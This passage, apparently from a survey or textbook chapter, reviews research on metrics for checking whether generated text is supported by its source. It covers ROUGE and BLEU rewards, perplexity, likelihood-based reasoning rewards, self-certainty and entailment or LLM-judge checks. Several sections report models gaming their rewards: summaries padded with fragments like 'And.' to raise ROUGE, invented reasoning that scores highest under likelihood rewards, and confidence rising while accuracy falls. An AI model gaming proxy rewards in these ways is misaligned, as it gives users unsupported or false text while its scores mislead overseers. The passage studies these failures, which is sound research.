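The model trained only on the reward had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and the lowest human ratings. Its most common fault was ending summaries with short, broken sentences. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button ends with fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and finally "And." That summary still scored a ROUGE-1 of 50.00, higher than the other two models' 41.58 and 44.00 for the same article.

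The formula for F1 suggests why such fragments pay. Suppose a summary of n words and a reference of m words have a common subsequence of L words, so that F1 is 2L/(n + m). If another word has a probability q of extending the subsequence, adding it raises the expected score whenever:

$$q > \frac{L}{n+m} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

At a ROUGE-L of 0.39, about the average for this model, adding any word with more than a 20 percent chance of matching the reference summary raises the expected score. Common words such as "in" and "and" could often meet that condition, even when they aren't part of a sentence. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward and found that the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length, often stopping mid-sentence.

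Adding the likelihood loss restored readability, and the mixed model also had the best relevance, but neither rating measured whether the articles supported the summaries. In the Button example, the ROUGE-only model's summary has Button finishing ahead of Nico Rosberg in a race that Button failed to start. The mixed model's summary is more readable but includes the sentence "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is also wrong. The article mentions 11 races since a collision in Belgium, and the team-mates are Rosberg and Hamilton.

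Two years later, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger summariser in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019). They also scored the summaries by question answering. One program blanked out names in the article's sentences, and a second tried to fill the gaps using only the summary. One score measured how well the second program's answers matched the missing names, and the other measured how much probability it gave to the correct names.

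| Measure | Before the ROUGE-L reward | After |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 42.24 | 45.62 |
| ROUGE-2 | 17.78 | 16.30 |
| ROUGE-L | 37.44 | 41.60 |
| Question answering, match with the right names | 14.91 | 13.64 |
| Question answering, probability of the right names | 40.12 | 37.90 |
| Readability (1 to 10) | 7.07 | 2.14 |
| Relevance (1 to 10) | 5.82 | 5.48 |

Even ROUGE-2 fell, which can happen because ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so a model can raise it without producing more of the reference's word pairs. According to Scialom and colleagues, the summaries often began sensibly and then drifted into meaningless text. The lower question-answering scores indicate that the summaries conveyed less of the articles' information. These scores don't test whether the article supports everything in the summary, because a summary could contain the answer to every question and still include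 an invented sentence.

Readability, judged by three raters on 50 articles, fell much further than in the earlier study. Scialom and colleagues say all their reward-trained models used the mixed loss, so adding a likelihood loss evidently doesn't always prevent this. It is unclear how much weight the likelihood loss had in the ROUGE model.

ROUGE did less harm when it was only part of the reward. When Scialom and colleagues combined ROUGE-L with the two question-answering scores, using weights fitted to human ratings, readability was 6.96 and relevance rose to 6.21. With equal weights, which gave ROUGE-L a larger share, readability dropped to 5.94.

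### How hard can a developer push?

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of optimisation using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N summaries and a program keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N means stronger optimisation, while the model stays the same.

Selecting summaries more strongly for ROUGE raised human preference for them at first and then lowered it. Preference peaked sooner, and at a lower level, than when selecting with reward models, which are trained to predict which of two summaries people will prefer.

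Reward models had the same weakness in a milder form. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised a summariser too strongly for a reward model, people's preference for its summaries eventually fell too. Böhm and colleagues also trained a reward on human ratings, and people rated the resulting summaries higher than those from systems trained on ROUGE. A reward based on human judgement seems to be a better target than word overlap, but it is still a proxy, and summaries that people prefer aren't necessarily better supported by their sources.

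### When a ROUGE reward made summaries more accurate

Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, found a clear benefit from training on ROUGE when they trained models to turn a radiologist's detailed X-ray findings into a short summary. Their paper opens with an example of how ROUGE can mislead. According to the human summary, a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) is present. A generated summary with the opposite finding has a ROUGE-L of 0.77, while a correct one in different words has only 0.44.

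Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second reward for factual accuracy. A program called CheXpert reads a summary and records whether it reports conditions such as pneumonia or a pneumothorax. The factual reward is the share of these entries that match the entries for the human summary. The full reward is a weighted sum:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\mathrm{ROUGE}} + \lambda_2 r_{\mathrm{facts}}$$

A similar reward for the loan example might give 1 for the right reason and 0 for a wrong one. With both weights at 0.5, false explanation B would get 0.45 and supported explanation A 0.50, so the factual reward would just outweigh B's advantage in wording.

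The training objective for every reward-trained model also included the likelihood loss. The table shows these models' results on reports from Stanford University Hospital and Rhode Island Hospital. Factual F1 measures how well the generated summaries agree with the human ones about which patients have each condition, averaged over conditions.

| Reward added to likelihood training | ROUGE-L, Stanford | Factual F1, Stanford | ROUGE-L, Rhode Island | Factual F1, Rhode Island |
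|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
| Facts | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| Both | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

Training with the ROUGE reward alone raised factual F1 by 7.3 points at Stanford, nearly three quarters of the gain from the factual reward. Zhang and colleagues call this their most surprising result, and it held at both hospitals.

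The material probably explains much of it. Radiologists write these summaries in compressed, standard phrases, so a difference in wording is more likely to be a difference in fact than in a news summary. The model without rewards also overused the phrase "no significant interval change". On Stanford reports, it wrote this for 34 percent of patients, compared with 17 percent for the radiologists. Where the radiologist had listed specific findings, the phrase would have had almost no overlap with the reference, so the model had to name findings to raise its ROUGE score. With both rewards, the share fell to 24 percent.

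Factual F1 compares a generated summary with the human summary rather than the source because CheXpert was less accurate on the detailed findings. To check the result, Zhang and colleagues had two radiologists read the full findings of 50 Stanford reports and rank the summaries without knowing who or what had written them. The model trained with both rewards was better than the one trained without rewards on factual correctness and completeness in 31 percent of comparisons, worse in 14 percent and tied in the rest. On fluency, it was better in 7 percent and worse in 33 percent.

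The radiologists' ratings are direct evidence about support, unlike the ratings in the news studies. Correctness improved while fluency got worse, so neither can stand in for the other. But the radiologists did not rate the model trained with ROUGE as its only reward, so the evidence for its gain comes solely from the comparison with human summaries.

### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

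The early failures came from small models that learned from one human summary per article. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried BLEU again on general instructions, mostly writing tasks, with modern language models and better references.

They first tested whether BLEU could predict which of two chatbot answers a user had preferred. Strong language models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the references. With five references, BLEU matched the users' preferences in 74.2 percent of cases. Always choosing the longer answer matched them in 65.1 percent, and two large reward models reached 76.7 and 77.6 percent. With references from a very small model, BLEU fell to 60.9 percent, below the result for choosing the longer answer.

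During training, the model wrote eight responses to each instruction, and a program compared each response's BLEU with the group's average. This average corresponds to the baseline in the loan example. In a group of explanation A, explanation B and "The loan was refused", the average BLEU would be 0.29, and only the false explanation B would score above it.

Chang and colleagues started with 50,000 instructions and kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model's BLEU was lowest. People wrote a little under half of the references in the full set, and language models wrote the rest. The table gives the average score on four benchmarks, with another language model as the grader. "Imitation" means ordinary likelihood training on the same references.

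| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitation, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, as many steps as the BLEU training | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved all three models. Compared with training on the reward model, the results were close for the larger Qwen model, 2.4 points lower for the smaller one and slightly better for Llama. The random reward did little or nothing for one Qwen model and made the other worse, so the improvement didn't come from reinforcement learning alone.

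As the last row shows, imitating the references for the same number of training steps did better than the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and about as well on Llama. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having good references. Chang and colleagues caution that the two methods work too differently for any comparison to be strictly fair.

People found no sign of the broken text that training on ROUGE had produced in 2017. Two annotators compared 120 pairs of responses from the larger Qwen model, one trained with BLEU and the other with the reward model. One annotator judged the BLEU version at least as good in 67.5 percent of pairs, and the other in 52.5 percent. Both annotators had co-written the paper, but they did not know which response was which. They agreed with each other only moderately.

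### Were the BLEU-trained model's answers better supported?

Chang and colleagues report that BLEU training made answers more "factually grounded". They measured this with VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web search results. The table shows the percentage of claims that the search results supported, for versions of the larger Qwen model. FreshQA contains questions about current facts, LongFact contains prompts that call for long factual answers, and AskHistorians contains questions about history.

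| Training | FreshQA | LongFact | AskHistorians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 57.2 | 82.6 | 48.4 |
| Reward model | 56.0 | 81.6 | 45.0 |
| BLEU reward | 63.9 | 84.9 | 49.4 |

The BLEU-trained version did best on all three, though its lead over imitation was small on two of them. It also scored best or nearly best on a combined measure that accounts for how many supported claims an answer contains. A plausible reason is that strong references include correct names and figures, and matching those raises the BLEU score. In one of the paper's examples, the better answer gets credit for the "6.1" in "6.1 billion", the world's population in 2000.

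These figures measure factuality rather than support from a source, because the models answered from memory. The comparison leaves out the starting model, so it doesn't show how much BLEU training improved on that model.

Individual errors also remained after training. When asked about the world's oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model named Kane Tanaka, gave a wrong date of birth and claimed that she was still alive in October 2023. A wrong date changes only a few n-grams in a long answer, so training on BLEU does little to correct it.

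### What the BLEU result depends on

The choice of references made a large difference. In a smaller experiment on the 1,000 hardest instructions, the larger Qwen model averaged 45.3 with the original mixture of human and machine references and 42.4 with references from Claude. With references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, it averaged only 34.6, barely better than without training, although Gemini ranked highest among the models that wrote references.

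Reference length is the likely cause. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens and Claude's 300, while the model in training could write at most 512. Against a 670-token reference, even an excellent 512-token response would lose about a quarter of its BLEU to the brevity penalty. A strong model's references can therefore be a poor target if they are much longer than the responses being scored.

The choice of instructions also mattered. Training on the 1,000 hardest gave the average of 45.3, a random selection gave 40.7, and the easiest gave 33.4, slightly below the starting model. The choice made much less difference with the reward model.

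BLEU scores also matched human judgments poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where correct answers can take many forms. For example, "x = 1/2" and "2x = 1" are equivalent but share few n-grams. BLEU could have the same problem with explanations.

Chang and colleagues also had the model write out its reasoning before it answered. The average fell from 45.3 to 38.6, though they had to halve the number of responses processed at once, which may have contributed. They used BLEU to score only the final answer, so the reward would have been the same whether the reasoning was sound or invented.

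## What happens when a model is trained or chosen for low perplexity?

Few models are trained to raise BLEU or ROUGE, but almost every language model is first trained to lower perplexity. The likelihood training in the ROUGE experiments did this too, because it reduces log loss, the logarithm of perplexity. This training makes the model better at predicting its references, including the parts that their sources don't support.

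### How a model learns to add unsupported details

Suppose 30 percent of the reference explanations for refused loans mention a change of jobs that the source doesn't contain, and nothing in the source shows which ones will. If a model adds this detail with probability q, its expected loss for the choice is:

$$L(q) = -0.3\ln q - 0.7\ln(1-q)$$

| How often the model adds the detail | Expected loss |
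|---|---|
| 30% | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.76 |
| 1% | 1.39 |
| 0.1% | 2.07 |
| Never | Infinite |

The loss is lowest when the model invents the detail exactly as often as the references do. A model that invents it less often has a higher loss, because the loss grows without limit as the probability the model gives to text that does occur in the references approaches zero. Held-out references have the same fault, so a developer who chose the model with the lowest perplexity on them would also choose the one that invents the detail most often in this case.

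In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) argue that training for low perplexity is a cause of hallucination in summarisers. They checked 300 headlines from Gigaword, a large collection of news articles, and found that 35 percent contained facts missing from the text the model would see. One text reports that Microsoft is unveiling a new operating system, and its headline adds that the upgrade becomes available on "Thursday". A model that learns to give "Thursday" a high probability here will also put invented days into other headlines.

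### Dropping the references that are hardest to predict

The unsupported headlines were harder to predict, with an average log loss of 34.3 against 20.5 for headlines that followed from the text. More than 80 percent of the headlines with a loss above 40 contained new facts. Loss truncation, one of the methods that Ladhak and colleagues later tested for copying, relies on this difference. The model first trains on every example so that its losses become informative. The program then keeps a running estimate of a cut-off and skips examples with a loss above it. On Gigaword, Kang and Hashimoto set the cut-off to skip 60 percent of the examples.

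In the loan case, a model that adds the change of jobs 30 percent of the time has a loss of 1.20 on references with that detail and 0.36 on references without it, so truncation removes the references with the detail first. Once they are gone, this model still has a loss of 0.36, while a model that adds the detail 1 percent of the time has a loss of only 0.01, so training now favours the second model. But if 70 percent of the references added the detail, the supported references would have the higher loss, and truncation would remove them instead.

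To produce a headline, Kang and Hashimoto had the trained model write many candidates and picked one at random from the most probable tenth. Crowd workers then rated how much of each headline's information the article contained:

| Headline writer | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Loss truncation, choosing from the most probable tenth | 3.79 |
| Journalist | 3.63 |
| Ordinary training, searching for the most probable headline | 3.51 |
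| Ordinary training, picking words at random by probability | 2.96 |

About a third of the journalists' headlines go beyond the article, which makes the rating above theirs less surprising. The bottom two rows show that preferring probable text can reduce invention even without a change in training. The model's probabilities contained some information about whether the article supported the text, as they did in the detection experiments.

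The test doesn't show how much loss truncation contributed, because nobody applied the same selection step to the ordinary model. Selection also made the headlines much more alike. On a measure of diversity, the ordinary model scored 0.98, while loss truncation scored 0.88 without selection and 0.12 with it.

ROUGE-L barely changed, at 23.2 for loss truncation and 22.8 for two common ways of sampling from the ordinary model. Kang and Hashimoto had expected this, because text scores higher against the references when it reproduces the invented facts in them.

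### Hallucination from error-free training data

A low-perplexity model could still invent facts after the references were cleaned. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that some models must produce false statements even if every statement in their training data is true. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday.

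The argument starts from an old statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate. If 20 percent of the statements in a large collection occur exactly once, then about 20 percent of the true statements someone reads next will be absent from the collection. A good predictor of text therefore assigns about 20 percent of its probability to statements that aren't in the collection. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and for most kinds of arbitrary fact the false possibilities vastly outnumber the true ones. As a result, nearly all of the new statements the model generates are false.

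The formal result applies to calibrated models. Calibration here means that the statements a model generates with a given probability occur, on average, with the same probability in real text. With n training documents, the following holds for at least 99 percent of possible training sets:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{true statements}}{\text{false statements}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

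With a million documents, a million false statements for every true one and perfect calibration, a 20 percent share gives a hallucination rate of at least 0.20 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19 percent.

The proof assumes that each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, that the model writes without a prompt, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training data. Kalai and Vempala also prove versions with weaker assumptions, but these give weaker results. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one of these results becomes vacuous once the training set is too large relative to the number of unseen statements.

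The result does not cover facts that recur in the training data or follow a rule. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason why models must invent titles of books and articles, which usually appear in many places, or get arithmetic wrong. They also do not claim that hallucination is inevitable. A model could hallucinate less by declining to state anything it had not seen often, but it would then be badly calibrated and have higher perplexity on ordinary text.

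Training for low perplexity tends to produce the calibration that the proof requires. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a model's probabilities for a whole group of statements were too low, multiplying them by the same factor would reduce the log loss, so training that minimises the loss should correct such errors. They also extend the result to models that receive a question and may answer "I don't know". If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has had only this training should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

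### Tests that reward a guess

Developers train models further after this stage, and could teach them to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, compared with zero for admitting ignorance.

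"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 60 percent sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 9, or −3.0, by answering, so it should decline. At 95 percent it would average +0.5, so it should answer. The arithmetic is sound, but the paper does not test whether models graded this way hallucinate less.

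Both papers are mainly about answers from memory, whereas an explanation usually has its source at hand. Kalai and Vempala say there is no clear statistical argument that hallucinations must occur when the source is available, because a program that can check texts against their source can discard the bad ones. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models that search for documents. The two positions are compatible because Kalai and colleagues' general result ties a model's error rate to how hard it is to tell valid statements from errors, and recognising the reason for a refusal in a loan file should be much easier than recognising a stranger's birthday.

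For explanations, references that add details not in the source are probably the more important problem. The argument about rare facts applies again when the source lacks the information the explanation needs. For example, if the loan file gives no reason, a model that must supply one can only guess.

### Choosing the model with the lowest perplexity

Perplexity can also mislead a developer choosing the most accurate of several existing models. One cause is the averaging that hides a wrong digit in a long string. Veličković and colleagues prove this effect using a continuity result for transformers. If two long inputs have the same length, end in the same token and differ in a small enough share of their positions, the model gives nearly the same next-token probabilities for both.

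One digit is a tiny share of a very long string, so a model that confidently copies the original string will write it again when given a version with one digit changed, and get that digit wrong. The proof requires a model that encodes token positions in a common way, always picks the most probable digit, and copies the original with equal confidence at every length. The noisy Gemma results suggest that the last condition is an idealisation.

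As the strings get longer and the loss on the original string approaches zero, the gradient from the changed string also shrinks towards zero, so training can barely correct the mistake. A single false reason in a long explanation could be similarly hard to correct if the program averages the loss over the whole explanation.

Averaging is not the only cause, because perplexity also depends on how confident a model is. Veličković and colleagues consider questions with two possible answers and a model that always gives its chosen answer the same probability c, its confidence. If a is the share of questions it gets right, the perplexity of the correct answers is:

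$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\big(-a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)\big)$$

The formula can favour the less accurate of two models in either direction:

| Comparison | Accuracy | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 70% | 0.70 | **1.84** |
| Model Q | 75% | 0.95 | 2.20 |
| Model R | 90% | 0.60 | 1.74 |
| Model S | 85% | 0.85 | **1.53** |

Q is more accurate than P but has higher perplexity, because it gives its wrong answers too much probability. At a confidence of 0.95, Q would need an accuracy of 81 percent to match P's perplexity. R has higher perplexity than S because it gives too little probability to its answers, which are mostly correct.

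P may be the better choice for someone who relies on the probabilities, for example to decide which answers a person should check. But a reader who sees only the text of an explanation gets more right answers from Q.

Veličković and colleagues tested how often the problem occurs in practice by training a small transformer to decide whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. They saved a copy of the model every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 digits, lower perplexity strongly predicted higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94 between log-perplexity and accuracy. On strings of 128 digits the correlation was positive, so copies with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities.

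This is one artificial task, chosen because it is hard for transformers to extend to longer strings. The result suggests that perplexity is safest for comparing models on material like their training data. A developer who chooses a model by its perplexity on short loan files and then uses it on 50-page ones takes a larger risk.

### Rewarding reasoning that makes the answer more probable

Since 2025, researchers have also used perplexity as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning, a program adds the reference answer after it, and the reward depends on the probability the model assigns to that answer. This removes the need for a program that checks answers, which is easy to write for arithmetic but not for open questions.

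*NOVER* (2025) computes what it calls reasoning perplexity. If x is the question, t the reasoning and g the reference answer, with |g| and |t| their lengths in tokens, then:

$$P_r=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\sum_{i}\ln p(g_i\mid x,t,g_{<i})}{|g|\,\big(1+\ln|t|\big)}\right)$$

The model writes eight responses to each question, and those with the lowest reasoning perplexity get the highest rewards. For questions with one correct answer, only the top-ranked response gets a reward. The ranking is relative, so one response gets the top reward even if the reasoning in all eight is bad.

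The table compares NOVER with ordinary likelihood training on the same reference answers ("imitation"). The averages cover seven collections of tasks, from general reasoning to story writing and translation. The false-premise questions come from a separate collection of conversations. Some questions in that collection have no answer, such as what a character thinks of a film when that character was absent from the discussion.

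| Method | Average, Qwen2.5 3B | Average, Qwen2.5 7B | False premises, 3B | False premises, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.2% | 31.1% | 12.4% | 14.6% |
| Starting model, told to reason | 27.6% | 34.6% | 14.2% | 19.3% |
| Imitation | 30.5% | 38.9% | 26.5% | 29.7% |
| NOVER | 39.4% | 47.3% | 18.7% | 23.4% |

NOVER raised the averages by eight or nine points over imitation but did worse on the false premises. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses the model already produces, and the starting model rarely refused to answer. This is a serious weakness for explanations, because staying supported by the source includes recognising when it gives no reason.

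*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the average probability of the answer's tokens as the reward, instead of perplexity. Perplexity depends on the geometric mean, which reacts strongly to a single improbable token. In the paper's example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 moves the geometric mean from 0.18 to 0.32, but the ordinary average only from 0.54 to 0.55. Averaging therefore makes the reward less sensitive to a harmless synonym, but it must also make it less sensitive to the one word that names the reason in an explanation.

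They then subtract the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, so that an answer which was easy to predict anyway earns little. The averages below are for seven tests of reasoning, mostly in science and mathematics:

| Reward | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.9 | 35.6 | 40.9 |
| Rules that check the answer | 25.3 | 38.5 | 52.6 |
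| Probability of the reference answer (RLPR) | 26.0 | 42.3 | 53.6 |

The probability reward did at least as well as the rules for all three models, but its lead was about one point or less for two of them.

The probability of a whole answer shrinks with every token, so long answers leave almost no reward to learn from. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that rewards based on this raw probability stopped working on long answers, and that log-probability was the only option that performed well in every setting tested. The paper presents this reward's match with the ordinary training loss as an advantage, but for explanations the reward also shares the loss's fault. If the reference answer mentions an invented change of jobs, the reward is highest for whatever reasoning makes that invention most probable.

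### How invented reasoning can earn the reward

Even with a perfect reference answer, a high score on these rewards doesn't show that the reasoning is supported. *GeneralThinker* (2026), which also uses the answer's log-probability, treats a high value as a sign that the reasoning is more compatible with producing the correct answer, but unsupported reasoning can be compatible with it too.

Suppose the question is why the bank refused the loan, the reference answer is "income", and the model gives that word a probability of 0.80 from the source alone. It might then write any of the following (the probabilities are invented):

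| Reasoning | Supported by the source? | Probability of "income" afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her income was below the limit, and her credit history was good. | Yes | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Her credit was poor too, but the bank looked only at income. | No | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| She changed jobs and her income collapsed, so income was the reason. | No | 0.97 | 0.17 |

The invented story about a change of jobs scores highest because it supports the answer most strongly. Subtracting the score obtained without any reasoning doesn't change the ranking, because it lowers every row by the same 0.80.

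The model may behave better on difficult questions, because it writes its reasoning before the program inserts the reference answer and so can't work backwards from it. In a hard calculation, correct steps are usually the most reliable way to make the right result probable. The reward is least informative when the model already knows the answer, because almost any confident text will then make that answer probable. That is the case here, where the model explains a decision that the source states outright.

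*NOVER* gives an example in which training replaced hallucinated reasoning with a sound version, but its main results, like those of Yu and colleagues, measure only whether the final answers are right. Correct answers are at best indirect evidence that the reasoning is sound. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that experiments on artificial tasks found only a weak causal link between valid reasoning and correct answers.

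Rewards that check the final answer directly also don't measure how the model reached it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that they encourage models to guess an answer and then verify it, since the reward is the same as for deriving it. The paper says this still needs to be tested in a controlled experiment.

Scoring each step separately gives more detail but still doesn't test whether the step is true. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the reference answer's log-likelihood after successive steps of the reasoning. In the loan example, this method would show that "she changed jobs and her income collapsed" made the answer more probable, and would therefore count the sentence as progress.

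Some researchers treat a sudden rise in the answer's probability as a warning. In *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026), one model rewrites questions to make them easier for another model to solve. If a rewrite lowers the perplexity of the correct answer too much, it is penalized on the assumption that it leaks the answer. Under a likelihood reward, the same large drop would score highest.

*NOVER* also reports cruder failures in training runs without its safeguards. Some runs ended in long, garbled reasoning. In others, the model's reasoning shrank to little more than a keyword, such as the name of the question's subject. The formula may encourage long reasoning because its divisor grows with the reasoning's length. If padding the reasoning from 10 to 100 tokens leaves the answer's probability unchanged, the reasoning perplexity can still fall from 1.35 to 1.20.

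Two changes made training stable. The program regularly updated the copy of the model that calculates perplexity, and it added a reward for responses that achieved lower perplexity with fewer tokens. These changes control the length and form of the reasoning, but neither compares it with a source.

### Training a model to be more certain

Some methods reward the model for its own confidence, without using a reference answer. According to *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025), the rationale is that correct responses tend to have lower entropy, though other researchers want higher entropy during training so that the model keeps exploring different solutions.

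*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced a method of this kind called Intuitor. Its reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's probabilities are from an even spread over the whole vocabulary V, averaged over the response. At one position, with p_v as the probability of token v, it is:

$$-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v}\ln\big(|V|\,p_v\big)$$

If the vocabulary had only four words, a probability of 0.85 for "income" and 0.05 for each of the others would score 0.90. A probability of 0.85 for "credit" would score the same, and raising it to 0.97, with 0.01 for each of the others, would score 2.08. The reward is therefore higher for a confident false reason than for a less confident true one.

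Training a model for low perplexity can still improve it at first, if the responses it is surest of are more often right. But the model can also become more certain without becoming more accurate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes how even ordinary rewards for success can contribute to this. Training makes successful responses more probable, so the model tries fewer alternatives, finds fewer new solutions and narrows its choices further. A reward for certainty encourages this narrowing directly.

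Training a model for low perplexity could make perplexity less useful for detecting hallucinations, because a model that has learned to assign high probability to everything it generates will have low perplexity even when it is wrong.

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) found that Intuitor's reward, the model's average self-certainty, could keep rising while the accuracy of its reasoning fell. In one example, average self-certainty rose from 93.74 at the best point in training to 101.60 at the end, and the final model checked its work repeatedly but still gave a wrong answer. Certainty also became more uneven within responses, and late in training it varied more from token to token than under the paper's own method. Because the reward was an average, a response could score highly even if certainty was low for some tokens.

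## Do entailment checks and language-model judges do better?

Researchers have built four kinds of automatic check to test whether a source supports an explanation: entailment models, question answering, claim checking and LLM judges. The older metrics BLEU, ROUGE and perplexity were not designed for this. Each of the four checks uses a trained model to compare the explanation with its source, and that model can misread either text.

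### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first. To check an explanation, a program supplies the source as the first text and the explanation as the second.

SummaC, one of the methods that *TRUE* (2022) compares, splits both texts into sentences and tests every pair. Each sentence of the explanation keeps its highest probability, and the final score is the average over the explanation's sentences. The loan source has one sentence about income and one about credit history, so a good entailment model might give these results (the probabilities are invented):

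| Explanation | Follows from the income sentence | Follows from the credit sentence | Score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She did not earn enough to qualify. (A) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 |
| The loan was refused because her credit was too low. (B) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| The loan was refused because her credit history was good. | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| The loan was refused because her income was too low after she changed jobs. | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.57 |

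Only A is supported, and only A gets a high score, although it shares no words with the source.

Testing sentences in pairs can miss support that is spread across several source sentences. Suppose the source is "The limit was 30,000 euros. Her income was 24,000 euros." The explanation "Her income was below the limit" follows from the two sentences together but from neither alone, so both pairs would get a low entailment probability. Giving the model the whole source avoids this, but then the model has to process a longer text.

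### Question answering

A question-answering check picks phrases from the explanation and writes a question that each phrase answers. A second model answers the questions from the source alone, and the check compares its answers with the original phrases. FEQA works this way and did better than word overlap on news summaries. Q² does the same but uses an entailment model to compare the answers, so that synonyms can match.

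Explanation B might produce two questions. The answer to "What was refused?" is "the loan" in both texts. The answer to "What was too low?" is "her credit" in the explanation but "the applicant's income" in the source, which exposes the error. But the average score is still 0.5, and it would be higher if B contained more correct details.

Explanation A is harder to test because the only obvious phrase to ask about is "she". The question would be "Who did not earn enough to qualify?", which assumes the reason is true, so the answer doesn't test it.

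### Claim checking

A claim checker splits the explanation into short statements and verifies each one with an entailment model or a language model. *HalluScan* (2026) uses the share of supported claims as the score:

$$\text{support score} = \frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of claims}}$$

The explanation with the invented job change contains three claims: the loan was refused, the reason was her low income, and she changed jobs. The source supports the first two, so the explanation's claim-check score is 2/3. Its ROUGE recall was a perfect 1.00. Unlike ROUGE recall, a claim check also identifies the invented part, so a person can correct or delete it.

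The share of supported claims can be misleading, because adding "Her credit history was good" would raise it to 3/4 without removing the invented claim. For explanations, reporting whether any claim failed is safer.

Splitting an explanation into claims can also hide an error. "The loan was refused because her credit history was good" joins two true statements with a false "because". If the program separates them and drops the link, both pass and the score is 1. A claim checker for explanations therefore has to treat "X was the reason for Y" as a separate claim.

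When there is no fixed source, the program has to find evidence first. The checker in *HalluHard* (2026) searches the web for each claim and can fetch the full text of cited pages. It uses a language model to determine when the evidence is sufficient, with a limit of five searches.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a general language model given written instructions for grading. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* includes a typical prompt. The judge receives an article, a question and an answer, and must use only the information in the article. It accepts direct inferences and remarks that make no factual claim, but it labels the whole answer a hallucination if any other content is unsupported. The judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

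The wording of the prompt determines what the judge measures. *HalluScan* prompts its judge to assess claims against the context and general knowledge, so the judge might accept "Banks lend less to people who have just changed jobs" because it is plausible, even if the loan file doesn't mention it.

### Comparing the checks with word overlap

*TRUE* compared twelve metrics on eleven collections of text that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with a source. The collections included the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied, replies in conversations, and claims for fact-checking. *TRUE* used the source as the reference for BLEU and ROUGE.

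The table gives the AUROC for three of the collections and the average over nine. The average leaves out two collections that overlap with SummaC's training data. PAWS contains pairs of sentences that use nearly the same words, often in a different order. BEGIN is an early, smaller version of the dialogue collection from Dziri and colleagues.

| Method | BBC summaries | PAWS | BEGIN | Average of nine |
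|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.779 | 0.864 | 0.826 | 0.815 |
| SummaC | 0.713 | 0.882 | 0.820 | 0.814 |
| Q² | 0.687 | 0.897 | 0.797 | 0.807 |
| Average of these three | 0.766 | 0.912 | 0.862 | 0.860 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.475 | 0.822 | 0.864 | 0.692 |
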